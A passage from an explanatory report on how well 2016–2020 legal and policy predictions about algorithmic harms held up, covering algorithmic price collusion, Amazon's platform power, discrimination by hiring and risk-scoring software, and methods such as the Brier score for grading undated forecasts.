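# How accurate were legal and policy predictions about algorithmic harms, 2016 to 2020?

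## The debate of 2016 to 2020 and the legal terms it used

Between about 2016 and 2020, regulators, lawyers and economists in the United States and Europe argued about what harm algorithms would do and whether existing law could deal with it. An algorithm here is a set of rules that a computer follows to turn data into an output such as a price, a search ranking or a risk score. People in the debate worried that pricing software would let competitors keep prices high, that a few online platforms would become impossible to dislodge, and that automated scoring would disadvantage people by race or sex. One camp, the Warners, predicted serious harm that existing law would miss. The other, the Sceptics, predicted that the harm would be rare or small, or that existing law would cope.

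### Why the worries arose together

By the mid-2010s firms could continuously collect prices, purchases and personal records and act on them automatically. Airlines and large retailers had set prices by computer for years, but now small shops could too. Companies such as Feedvisor and RepricerExpress rented repricing software to any seller on Amazon, and Amazon supplied near real-time updates on the lowest offers for a product. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) tracked 1,641 best-selling products over four months and looked for sellers whose prices moved in step with a target, such as the lowest competing offer. It identified 543 sellers who were very probably using an algorithm. The study did not observe the sellers' software, and best-sellers attract more sellers than ordinary goods do, so the figure is weak evidence of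 how common algorithmic pricing was across Amazon.

European figures supported the same conclusion. Most of the retailers that answered the questionnaires for the European Commission's *Final report on the E-commerce Sector Inquiry* (2017) tracked their competitors' online prices. Two thirds of those retailers, or at least a third of all respondents, used software to adjust their own prices in response.

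Meanwhile Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple had grown very large. Amazon took in $89 billion in 2014 and had 244 million active customers. Outside sellers accounted for 40 per cent of the items sold on its site, so Amazon both ran a marketplace and competed in it. Apple was in a similar position with its App Store. Early concern about these firms focused on their data. *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues* (Modrall, 2017) described how attention then moved from companies that shut out rivals by hoarding data to companies that hold much the same data and might use algorithms to collude.

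By 2016, American lenders had relied on credit scores for decades, and vendors had begun to sell employers software that ranked job applicants. Judges in nine US states were receiving computed risk scores when they sentenced defendants, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, and officials elsewhere used such scores to set bail.

### Landmarks of the debate

That investigation, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), appeared on 23 May 2016 and became the best-known case in the argument about discrimination. It reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote about the investigation the next day on her blog, mathbabe, in *ProPublica report* (2016), and noted that her forthcoming book, *Weapons of Math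 Destruction*, dealt with the same class of models.

In November, the law professors Ezrachi and Stucke (2016) published *Virtual Competition*, a book on competition that warned of computers colluding and of online markets changing to shoppers' disadvantage. Price (2016), in *The Web Taketh Away*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine, contrasted this with the usual view that the web was "practically like Santa Claus" for consumers.

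Governments took up the subject in June 2017, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that compares economic policy, held a roundtable on algorithms and collusion. In the background paper, *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), OECD staff wrote that there was still no empirical evidence of how algorithms affected prices, and that advanced learning software might still be rare outside a few industries. Forecasters therefore had theory, a handful of cases and very little data. Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017), who helped write the paper, reported that summer that some commentators thought the subject hardly more serious than stories of machines taking control over humans.

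In November 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, held two days of hearings on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). The transcript of the second day, in the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), includes a panel on collusion, another on market structure and a talk by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for testing face-analysis software for racial and gender bias. Bruce Hoffman, then head of the agency's competition bureau, reckoned that 95 per cent of upcoming competition law conferences had a panel on algorithms or AI. He recalled one in Brussels about a year earlier where he thought nobody in the room understood how the technology worked.

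Reports on digital platforms followed. In 2018 the British finance minister appointed the Digital Competition Expert Panel, led by Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist. The panel published *Unlocking digital competition* in March 2019. A panel member, writing for Cambridge's Bennett School in 2019, described the report as one of a series of inquiries in countries from Australia to Germany. In June 2019 a US congressional subcommittee began to investigate Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Its majority staff gathered nearly 1.3 million documents and released their findings in October 2020 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets*.

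### Express collusion, tacit collusion and the need for an agreement

Competitors collude when they hold prices up together instead of undercutting each other. In a town with two petrol stations, express collusion means that the owners meet or telephone and agree to charge €1.60 a litre. In tacit collusion the owners never speak, but drivers pay the same price. Each owner can see the other's sign, expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting too, and separately concludes that €1.60 is the best price to charge.

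Silent collusion can last when rivals respond quickly to price cuts. Suppose a town has two petrol stations that pay €1.50 a litre, the town buys 10,000 litres a day, and hard competition would bring the price down to €1.52. At €1.60, each station sells half the petrol and earns €500 a day. If one cuts its price to €1.59 and takes every customer, it earns €900 a day until its rival reacts. Both then drop to €1.52 and earn €100 a day each. If the rival takes a week to notice, the price-cutter gains €2,800, which takes a week of low prices to wipe out. If the rival responds within an hour, the gain is only about €17, and an hour of low prices wipes it out. Repricing software shortens the delay, which is why interest in this old economics topic revived.

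Competition law generally bans the petrol owners' phone call but allows them to watch each other silently. According to the OECD paper, economists focus on the outcome, while the legal test depends on how competitors reached it. One reason for the distinction is fairness, since a firm that observes its rival and picks the most profitable price is doing what any sensible firm does. The other is practical. A judge can forbid two owners to talk, but it is hard to say what she should order the silent ones to do. Hoffman raised the same difficulty about software at the FTC hearing, where he asked whether the solution would be to make companies program their algorithms to make bad decisions.

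Not everyone accepts the line between tacit and express collusion. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 2011 that coordinated high prices do the same economic damage however firms arrive at them, and that courts should read "agreement" more broadly. Judge Richard Posner warned against treating tacit collusion as if it were express. The dispute is older than pricing software and was still unresolved when the debate of 2016 to 2020 began.

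Liability therefore depends on what counts as an agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court does not require a written or formal agreement, but it does require a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Matching prices alone do not prove this, so courts look for "plus factors", evidence that the firms were coordinating and not merely reacting to each other. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers agreements, which the courts describe as a concurrence of wills, and also "concerted practices", where firms have had direct or indirect contact meant to influence each other's conduct.

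Suppose a café owner announces at a traders' evening that her coffee will cost €3 from Monday, and on Monday every café in the street charges €3, though nobody has promised anything. In Europe the announcement could well amount to a concerted practice. An American court would treat it as a plus factor from which a jury might infer an agreement. Neither rule would apply if the cafés had simply seen her new price board and matched it.

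Competitors can also coordinate through a go-between, for instance if every café gives its price plans to the same coffee supplier knowing that the others do too. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. A firm that supplies pricing software can also be the hub. The hardest case for the law is autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which separate pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to and without communicating, because there is no conversation or go-between to point to.

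In the United States, the FTC can also use section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". Section 5 reaches further than the Sherman Act, so the FTC has used it against a firm that only invited a rival to collude. According to the OECD paper, when the FTC relies on section 5 alone, it has tended to ask only that the conduct stop.

### Monopoly, abuse and network effects

Other rules apply to a single powerful firm. Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolization, and Article 102 of the EU treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position. The Digital Competition Expert Panel stated the principle they share: being a monopoly is not wrong in itself, and may reflect a better product, but a dominant firm must not protect, extend or exploit its position unfairly.

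A town's only hardware shop is lawful if it outlasted the others by being cheaper and better stocked. It runs into legal trouble when it threatens to drop any wholesaler that supplies a new competitor. American law generally prohibits only this kind of exclusion and lets a lawful monopolist charge what it likes, while European law can also treat excessive prices as an abuse. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about half, while American courts usually require a considerably larger share to find monopoly power.

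Network effects explain why this mattered so much for platforms. A service has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Ten users of a messaging app make 45 pairs of people who could message each other and a hundred make 4,950, so a newcomer with a better app has little to offer until people's friends move too. Economists say such markets can "tip" towards one winner. The Digital Competition Expert Panel listed other causes of tipping, including economies of scale and users' habit of keeping a device's default options. A firm can become dominant in these ways without breaking any rule, so an enforcer has to find a separate act of exclusion or exploitation.

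### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law also distinguishes conduct from outcomes, but in American law either can be grounds for a case. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. A delivery company that refuses to hire women commits disparate treatment. One that requires every applicant to lift 40 kilograms, although its parcels never weigh more than 10, risks a finding of disparate impact.

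Suppose 80 of 100 men pass that lifting test and 40 of 100 women do, half the men's rate. Under a rule of thumb US agencies adopted in 1978, a pass rate below four fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. The company must then show that the test is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if it does, the applicants can win by showing that another test would work as well with less harm and that the company refused to use it.

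Software made the second doctrine, disparate impact, important because a program can leave out race and sex and still score people on things correlated with them, such as postcode or work history, without anyone intending the result. During the debate, American law recognised disparate impact claims in employment and housing, and regulators applied the idea to lending. In criminal courts, a defendant could not defeat a risk score just by showing that it disadvantaged one race more than others, because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection covers only intentional discrimination. EU law has similar categories, direct and indirect discrimination, which its directives apply to employment and, for race and sex, to the supply of goods and services.

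### Who enforces the rules, and how a case proceeds

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Justice Department, FTC, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs | European Commission, national competition authorities, private plaintiffs in national courts |
| Monopolization or abuse of dominance | The same bodies | The same bodies |
| Discrimination | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (jobs), housing department (housing), Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and bank regulators (credit), Justice Department, private plaintiffs | National courts and equality bodies |

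A competition case usually starts with a complaint from a customer or rival, or with a cartel member who confesses in return for leniency. Investigators then demand documents and question witnesses. In the United States, the agency in charge, either the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, may drop the matter, settle or sue. The Justice Department sues in court, and only it can prosecute price-fixing as a federal crime, which carries up to ten years in prison for individuals. The Federal Trade Commission can sue in court or bring the case before its own administrative judge.

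A defendant in a civil suit will normally begin by asking the judge to dismiss it. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a complaint that alleges only parallel conduct fails at this stage, before the plaintiff can see the defendant's documents. This makes it hard to sue over suspected collusion by software when the only evidence is the prices. Cases that survive move on to an exchange of evidence, a trial on whether the defendant broke the law, often a separate hearing on the remedy, and appeals. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

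In Europe the Commission both investigates and decides. It sends the company a statement of objections, hears its reply and issues a decision, with a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, in the Court of Justice. The Commission may instead close the case by making the company's own promises binding.

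Besides fines and damages, an enforcer can seek a structural or a behavioural remedy. A structural remedy breaks up a company or makes it sell a business, such as an app store. A behavioural remedy orders a company to act differently, for example by listing rivals' apps on equal terms.

Discrimination cases begin more often with one person's complaint than with a market inquiry. An American worker must normally file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own agency. The commission investigates, tries to broker a settlement, and then either sues or lets the worker sue. Remedies include back pay and an order to drop or change the discriminatory test. In EU countries, the worker goes to a national court or tribunal, and once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In both systems, she first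 has to learn that a score played a part in the decision. ProPublica found that criminal defendants rarely saw how their scores were calculated, even though their lawyers usually received the scores.

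## How to score a prediction that gave no date and no probability

Most forecasts of algorithmic harm between 2016 and 2020 used "may" or "could" and gave no date. Such a forecast cannot be proven wrong, because the harm may still happen. Anyone scoring one has to choose a deadline and a probability first, and different choices can give opposite results.

### Turning a sentence into a testable claim

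A typical example is the prediction in the OECD's 2017 paper on collusion that "algorithms may enable firms to replace explicit collusion with tacit co-ordination". "Explicit collusion" here means collusion by express agreement.

"Algorithms" could mean anything from a spreadsheet rule to a program that learns by trial and error. The paper is about programs that watch rivals' prices, follow a leader, send signals or teach themselves, so a scorer can fairly read "algorithms" as "software that sets or recommends prices" and "firms" as "two or more competitors in the same real market".

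The outcome is harder to specify because nobody can observe tacit co-ordination directly. A researcher can check whether prices rose after competitors adopted the software, compared with similar markets where competitors did not adopt it, and look for signs of contact between the firms. The word "replace" also implies that the same firms would otherwise have had to talk. Nobody can know that, so the testable version leaves it out and is a little easier to satisfy than the original.

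The sentence also gives no date or place. An end date of December 2026 allows nine and a half years, which favors the forecaster because the prediction has more time to come true. The place can be the United States or the European Union, since most of the argument concerned their law. The evidence should be a study of real sales or a finding by a court or competition authority. The claim then becomes: by December 2026, evidence from a real market in the United States or the EU will show that competitors' pricing software raised prices without any agreement or communication between the competitors.

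In *CAPphrase*, an online quiz whose results came out in 2026, Kucharski asked more than 5,000 people to put a percentage on each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from the data that the median answer for "may happen" was 40 per cent and that four fifths of answers lay between 20 and 60. The answers for "could happen" and "might happen" were almost the same. So 30 per cent is an ordinary reading of "may", while about nine in ten people would choose a figure below 70 per cent. The quiz takers were mostly educated British and American people, so they don't represent the public, but they are fairly similar to the readers of policy papers.

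The Sceptics' words also need to be converted into probabilities. People take "unlikely" to mean about a 20 per cent chance, with most answers between 5 and 30 per cent, so a Sceptic who called a harm unlikely was not necessarily a bad forecaster if the harm then happened.

### Five kinds of claim

"May" can also mean only that something is possible. The OECD sentence can be read this way, in which case a laboratory demonstration would confirm it. Much of the disagreement over who was right comes from people treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another, and the OECD paper contains all five kinds.

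| Kind of claim | How it appears in the OECD's 2017 paper | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is possible | Software may let firms co-ordinate without an agreement | One working example, even in a laboratory |
| It is common | Tacit collusion could become more frequent, even in markets with many sellers | Evidence from many markets |
| It does much harm | Consumers could suffer substantially | The size of the price rise and the amount of trade it affects |
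| The law will miss it | Rules on agreements do not reach firms that had no contact | Proven harm that enforcers could not stop |
| Governments will act | Policy makers might need to rethink what counts as an agreement | A new law, new guidance or a new kind of case |

In an annex to the paper, OECD staff extended the example of the two petrol stations and proved that any number of firms can sustain collusion if they see every price and respond instantly. The proof shows that collusion is possible, but not that it is common. The staff added that firms that can collude will not necessarily do so, since a small seller may prefer to stay outside and undercut the others. Of the eight market features they listed as affecting collusion, they judged that algorithms made two more favourable to it (transparent prices and frequent interaction) and two less favourable (innovation and differences in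 costs). They called the effect on two others ambiguous and expected no effect on the remaining two.

Further down the table, too, one claim can be true while another is false. A practice confined to one large market, such as rented housing, could do much harm without being common. If the law fails to cover a practice that hardly ever occurs, a Warner would be right about the law and a Sceptic right about the danger. The OECD paper's claim about governments was conditional, since staff recommended a rethink only if research showed that algorithms were raising prices. If research never shows this, government inaction does not count against the staff.

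### What enforcement records and studies leave out

The enforcement record lags behind events. On 6 May 2010, US share indices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes, an event known as the Flash Crash. Five years later, the Justice Department charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, alleging that his program had placed large sell orders and cancelled them just before execution. Anyone who checked the record in 2014 would have found no charges against him and might have concluded that nobody had broken the law.

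The number of enforcement cases depends on political will as well as on how companies behave. In the United States, the president nominates the commissioners of the FTC and the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. A new administration can open or drop cases even when companies' conduct has not changed.

Many cases end without a ruling on the legal question. In the early 1990s the Justice Department investigated American airlines that sent their fares to a shared database. It believed that they announced price rises weeks ahead by listing fares with future sale dates, waited to see whether rivals matched them, and used fare codes and footnotes to negotiate over several routes at once. Proving an agreement would have been very hard. The airlines settled and promised to stop announcing most increases in advance. Lawyers still cite the case as an example of collusion by computer,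 but the settlement did not decide whether the airlines had broken the law.

The most serious defect for this debate is that the record contains only conduct that the law covers. In 2017 OECD staff knew of no case or investigation that showed self-taught programs colluding. A Sceptic would expect this because the harm is rare, and a Warner would expect it because the law does not cover the harm. The one criminal prosecution for algorithmic collusion that the staff knew of concerned people selling posters on Amazon who had agreed to use matching pricing programs. Agreements leave witnesses and messages, so they are over-represented in the record.

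Studies can detect lawful harm, but only where data is available. Researchers often study petrol because the product barely varies and stations post their prices in public. Those features also make collusion easier, so results from petrol probably exaggerate what happens in other markets. Researchers can rarely study prices that firms negotiate in private or software whose users do not disclose it.

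A laboratory result can be good evidence that a predicted mechanism is possible, but it is very weak evidence that the mechanism is common. OECD staff supported their worry about self-learning programs partly with research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to co-operate or cheat. In a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in 1984, the winning program copied its opponent's last move and achieved co-operation without any communication. That game has two players, two moves and fixed rewards, while an online shop may have hundreds of rivals, a price it can set to the cent and customers whose tastes change every month. A failure to produce co-operation in the laboratory would also prove little, since a large company may have better software and far more data than the researchers.

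### When a warning prevents the harm

Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse, the city closes it for repairs, and it stands for another fifty years. The engineer was right to give the warning even though the forecast proved wrong. Warnings about algorithms could work the same way, and some officials hoped they would. In 2017 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that companies could not escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program, and that they had to design their software to obey competition law. If companies complied, she helped make the Warners' forecasts wrong.

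Anyone whose prediction of harm failed can claim that the warning prevented the harm, so that claim needs its own evidence. Records may show that a company redesigned its software, or an agency wrote new guidance, and gave the warning as its reason. A harm that had begun to appear and then shrank after the warning is stronger evidence than one that never appeared. The best evidence is a comparison with places where nobody acted. If the harm didn't occur there either, the prediction was too pessimistic. When the records and the comparison both point to prevention, the prediction deserves partial credit. Otherwise, it should be scored only on what happened.

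Similarly, a Sceptic's prediction that existing law would cope was wrong if the harm stayed small because legislators passed a new law.

### The Brier score

For forecasts that do come with probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

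Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast rain for four days.

| Day | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rain | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
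| Tuesday | Dry | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Wednesday | Dry | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Thursday | Rain | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.17 | | 0.13 |

Ana was closer on three of the four days but has the worse score, because squaring gives heavy weight to her confident mistake on Tuesday. A related measure is calibration, which is how well a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. If Ben is well calibrated, it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which he says 70 per cent.

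Suppose a writer listed ten harms that "may" happen, and two did. If "may" means 30 per cent, the writer's Brier score is 0.17, much better than that of someone who always says 50 per cent. If it means 70 per cent, the score is 0.41, which is much worse. If eight of the ten harms had happened, the two scores would swap. A Brier score for the Warners or the Sceptics would therefore depend mostly on how the scorer translated their words into numbers.

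### How others have scored AI forecasts

Forecasts with dates and probabilities are easier to score, but scoring them still involves difficult judgements. In 2016 the research project AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how many years it would be until AI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks by February 2023, when the researchers had expected about 9. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19, which rose to 0.21 when Levermore reversed two verdicts, on winning at StarCraft and on explaining how a program plays a game.

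That is a modest success. The researchers would have scored about 0.27 if they had put every date 1.5 times further off, and 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times nearer. Both scores are worse than they would have got by always saying 50 per cent. Levermore called the verdicts "a little subjective" and gave a range of 7 to 15 completed tasks. The survey had asked whether a leading laboratory could do a task within a year if it chose to, but Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly done. If a researcher gave a task a 10 per cent chance after three years and a 50 per cent chance after ten, Levermore used 10 per cent for the years in between, which made the researchers look more cautious than they were.

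The annual State of AI Report (2026) publishes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them itself a year later. By the 2026 edition it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partial hit counts as half. The grading, listed in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is open to argument. The report gave a partial hit to a 2018 forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion, while admitting that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". It also gave a partial hit to a forecast that an AI media company would face an investigation over the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time". It gave a hit to a 2021 forecast that small image-recognition models would match the record accuracy of 90.88 per cent with a tenth of the parameters, but the model it cited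 reached 89.53 per cent with about a fifth.

Many of the predictions marked as misses came true after their deadline. The team predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between America and China, and marked this a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The forecast failed under a twelve-month limit, but it would have counted as fully correct if it had said only that this "may" happen, with no date.

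The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared events with the project's own scenario of very fast AI progress and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The mean across individual predictions was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent, but the forecasters rejected both figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would have given that subject nearly half the weight. Counting predictions about collusion would overweight some claims in the same way, since many Warners repeated one another.

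### Four verdicts

Undated predictions are better judged in words than with a score, provided that each verdict covers only one kind of claim and the same test applies to Warners and Sceptics. The end date for all the predictions is December 2026.

- **Borne out:** the thing happened, and a court finding, an admission or sound studies of real markets or decisions show it. A laboratory result is enough only for a claim that something is possible.
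- **Partly borne out:** it happened on a smaller scale, in fewer places or by a different route from the one predicted, or there is good evidence that the warning prevented it.
- **Not borne out:** the opposite happened, or competent people looked where the harm should have appeared and did not find it.
- **Undecided:** the studies conflict, the cases settled without a ruling, or nobody has been able to look.

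## What the warners predicted

The warners made much the same argument about three areas of law, that judges look for a particular sign of wrongdoing and software can do the damage without leaving that sign. In collusion cases the sign is an agreement between competitors, in monopoly cases it is usually a higher price for consumers, and in hiring cases it is a selection test that does not predict job performance.

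### Collusion without an agreement

In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) restated their book's argument and replied to economists who thought it far-fetched. They described four ways pricing software could help competitors collude, and petrol stations can illustrate all four.

In the messenger scenario, the station owners agree to charge €1.60 and install software that applies the price and punishes anyone who cheats. This is express collusion and plainly illegal, though the owners need to talk less often and so leave less evidence. In the hub-and-spoke scenario, the owners agree on nothing but all hire the same company to set their prices. In the predictable agent, which the 2020 article calls "tacit collusion on steroids", each owner separately programs her software to follow price rises and match any cut at once, knowing that this will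 probably raise prices for everyone. In the digital eye, or autonomous algorithmic collusion, each owner sets a self-learning program only to maximise profit, and the programs learn by trial and error that undercutting one another is unprofitable.

By 2020 most regulators accepted that the messenger and the hub could be a problem. The US government had told the OECD in 2017 that competitors' separate contracts with one pricing company could help prove an agreement if each competitor understood that the others would use the same algorithm. It also said that competitors who unknowingly adopted similar software were unlikely to be liable. The dispute was over the predictable agent and the digital eye, where Ezrachi and Stucke expected prices to rise even if nobody broke the law.

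Ezrachi and Stucke supported this with evidence from petrol markets. In Germany, five oil companies sold about 65 per cent of the fuel away from motorways, and station owners drove past their rivals several times a day to note prices. When Aral began a round of price rises, Shell followed exactly three hours later in 90 per cent of cases. The government then made stations report every price change immediately, so that drivers could find cheap petrol. One study found that petrol prices rose by 1.2 to 3.3 cents compared with a control group. After Chile made stations post their prices on a government website in 2012, their margins rose by 10 per cent on average. Ezrachi and Stucke expected software to have the same effect, because it shortens rivals' response time from hours to milliseconds.

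Both studies measured the effect of publishing prices, not of pricing software. In Chile, margins rose least, and sometimes fell, in the areas where drivers compared prices most, so publishing prices can also help buyers.

There was less evidence about the software itself. The Danish company a2i Systems advertised that its pricing software helped to avoid price wars. One customer was OK Benzin, whose roughly 700 stations had a quarter of Denmark's retail fuel market. The Wall Street Journal reported a trial in which stations using the software earned margins 5 per cent higher than those of a control group. Margins can also rise because software fits prices more closely to local demand, so the trial does not prove that competition had weakened. In a laboratory experiment, Nan Zhou and colleagues paired people with a program designed to draw them into collusion. These pairs took about 400 rounds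 to collude almost fully, while pairs of people took about 800. Each market had only two sellers, which is the easiest case for collusion.

Other warners explained why a program might collude better than a person. According to the OECD, the law professor Salil Mehra, who wrote about the "robo-seller", argued that software detects price changes more accurately than people do, does not act irrationally and is less likely to disrupt a collusive scheme by mistake. In 2019 the competition lawyer Michal Gal described an algorithm as a "recipe for action" that competitors can observe. If a seller can see that a rival's program matches every price cut within a minute, the two can keep prices high without an agreement.

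The warners could point to an American case about text message prices to show how little the law could do about this kind of collusion. The plaintiffs had an email in which a T-Mobile executive called the company's latest price increase collusive, but Judge Posner found nothing in the emails that pointed to more than tacit collusion. Programs that learn by trial and error don't leave emails like these, so Ezrachi and Stucke expected enforcers to have even less evidence. They wanted agencies to test pricing software in simulated markets and to look harder at mergers, even those that reduce the number of competitors only from five to four.

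Ezrachi and Stucke were less sure about the digital eye, in which self-learning programs collude without being told to. In experiments by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, two such programs came to collude in more than 60 per cent of cases, but they needed 850,000 rounds of practice on average. The economist Ai Deng pointed out that this would take 97 years at one price change an hour. Companies would therefore have to train the software in simulations first, and Ezrachi and Stucke noted that they might then discover it could collude and make it better at doing so. They also argued that the danger did not depend on self-learning programs. Companies in markets that already had tacit collusion would avoid these programs if they started price wars, and would keep using simple software that follows rivals' prices.

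The warners disagreed about how many markets were at risk. Ezrachi and Stucke expected algorithmic tacit collusion in a minority of markets, those where a few companies sell similar products, can quickly punish any company that cuts prices, and need not fear newcomers or powerful buyers. OECD staff thought that markets with many sellers might be at risk too.

The staff also described a new way for companies to signal to one another. A program could briefly raise its price in the middle of the night, when it would lose hardly any sales, and rivals' programs could treat this as a proposal. It is hard to say whether this counts as communication, and the staff expected software to create more such borderline cases.

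### Platforms that grow at a loss

*Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (Khan, 2016) made the best-known case that American law could not account for the power of online platforms. Since the late 1970s, American courts had judged competition mainly by consumer prices. A company engages in predatory pricing when it sells below cost to ruin its rivals. A plaintiff can win a predatory pricing case only by showing that the company could later raise prices and recover its losses, which lawyers call recoupment. Judges doubted that many companies would try predatory pricing, since it meant accepting certain losses for uncertain later profits.

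Khan, then a law student at Yale, argued that this reasoning fails for platforms because of network effects. Amazon's shoppers, for example, write reviews that help other shoppers, and their purchases and searches give Amazon data it can use to recommend more products. Growth is therefore worth more to a platform than to an ordinary shop, and losing money for years to grow can be sensible. Investors who understand this will cover the losses. Rivals without such investors give up, and one firm or a few come to dominate the market. They stay dominant because a newcomer would have to fund years of losses and win over customers who have good reasons to stay.

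Khan's main example was e-books. When Amazon launched the Kindle in 2007, it sold bestsellers for $9.99, less than it paid publishers. By 2009 it sold about 90 per cent of all e-books. Kindle owners had a reason to keep buying from Amazon, because its books used a format that limited which devices could read them. The Justice Department looked into the pricing and found no persuasive evidence of predatory pricing, because Amazon's e-book business as a whole made a profit. Khan thought the department should have looked at the bestsellers separately, because those books attracted and kept the customers.

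She also thought that Amazon could recover its losses in ways that a court would miss. Suppose a bookseller loses €1 on each of a million bestsellers and then charges publishers €2 million for recommending their books. It has more than recovered its losses without raising prices for readers. Amazon had asked the publisher Hachette to pay for services as basic as the pre-order button. By one account it also changed prices more than 2.5 million times a day, which made price increases hard to prove.

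Khan argued that Amazon kept its hold on customers partly through its Prime delivery subscription. Members spent about $1,500 a year on the site, compared with $625 for other customers, and according to one study fewer than 1 per cent of members were likely to consider a competing shop in the same session. People who already buy a lot from Amazon have the most reason to join, so these figures overstate Prime's effect. Her estimate that Amazon had 46 per cent of American online shopping came from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent local businesses.

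Amazon also had power over the sellers on its site. One seller's sales of stuffed-animal pillows fell from as many as 100 a day to 20 after Amazon began selling the same pillows at the same price and gave its own offer a better position on the page. A shop with its own brands can copy its suppliers, but Amazon also knew what shoppers had searched for and not found, and what they had left in their baskets. Sellers who disliked this had few other places to sell.

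Khan cited the companies that had tried to compete with Amazon as evidence that the market would not become competitive again. Amazon undercut Quidsi, an online seller of baby products, and then bought it. Amazon later reduced its discounts on baby products, and no new rival appeared. Jet.com, a start-up that set out to challenge Amazon, soon sold itself to Walmart.

*Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* also treated investors' behavior as a forecast. Amazon's shares traded at more than 900 times its earnings, and investors kept funding the taxi app Uber although it had lost $470 million on revenue of $415 million. The paper took this to mean that investors expected both companies to recover their losses. But investors might equally have expected Amazon to profit by being good at new businesses, such as renting out computing power, which had recently begun to make it consistently profitable.

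Khan proposed that courts presume predatory pricing when a platform with more than about 40 per cent of a market sells below cost, and that dominant platforms should not compete with the businesses that depend on them. Alternatively, she wrote, governments could accept the monopolies and regulate them like railways.

Three reports published in 2019 took up the economic part of this argument. They came from a British panel led by Jason Furman, from Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer, who advised the European Commission, and from a committee convened by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. All three agreed that digital markets tend to tip and that newcomers struggle to displace the winners, but they were less pessimistic than Khan about the law. Crémer and his co-authors thought EU treaty rules were flexible enough if enforcers applied them differently, while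 the British panel and the Stigler committee each wanted a new regulator for digital markets.

The staff of the US House subcommittee came closest to Khan's position in 2020, when they recommended separating dominant platforms from businesses that compete on them. Khan worked for the subcommittee by then, so its report is not independent support for her forecast.

### Discrimination without intent

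Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, how hiring software could discriminate without anyone intending it. The employer first has to define a good employee by something a computer can measure. A call centre might choose "stayed at least a year". If women have left sooner because the shifts clash with school hours, the software will rank women lower, even if they would have ranked equally with men on sales.

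Hiring software learns from past decisions, which may be unfair. If managers regularly turned down people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, the software learns to do the same. If the company has employed few older people, the software has few examples of good older workers to learn from.

The software may also use proxies, which are facts that predict performance but are correlated with race or sex. Evolv, which built software to predict which workers would quit, found that one of the best predictors was how far they lived from work. It left this out because American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race, but other companies kept it in.

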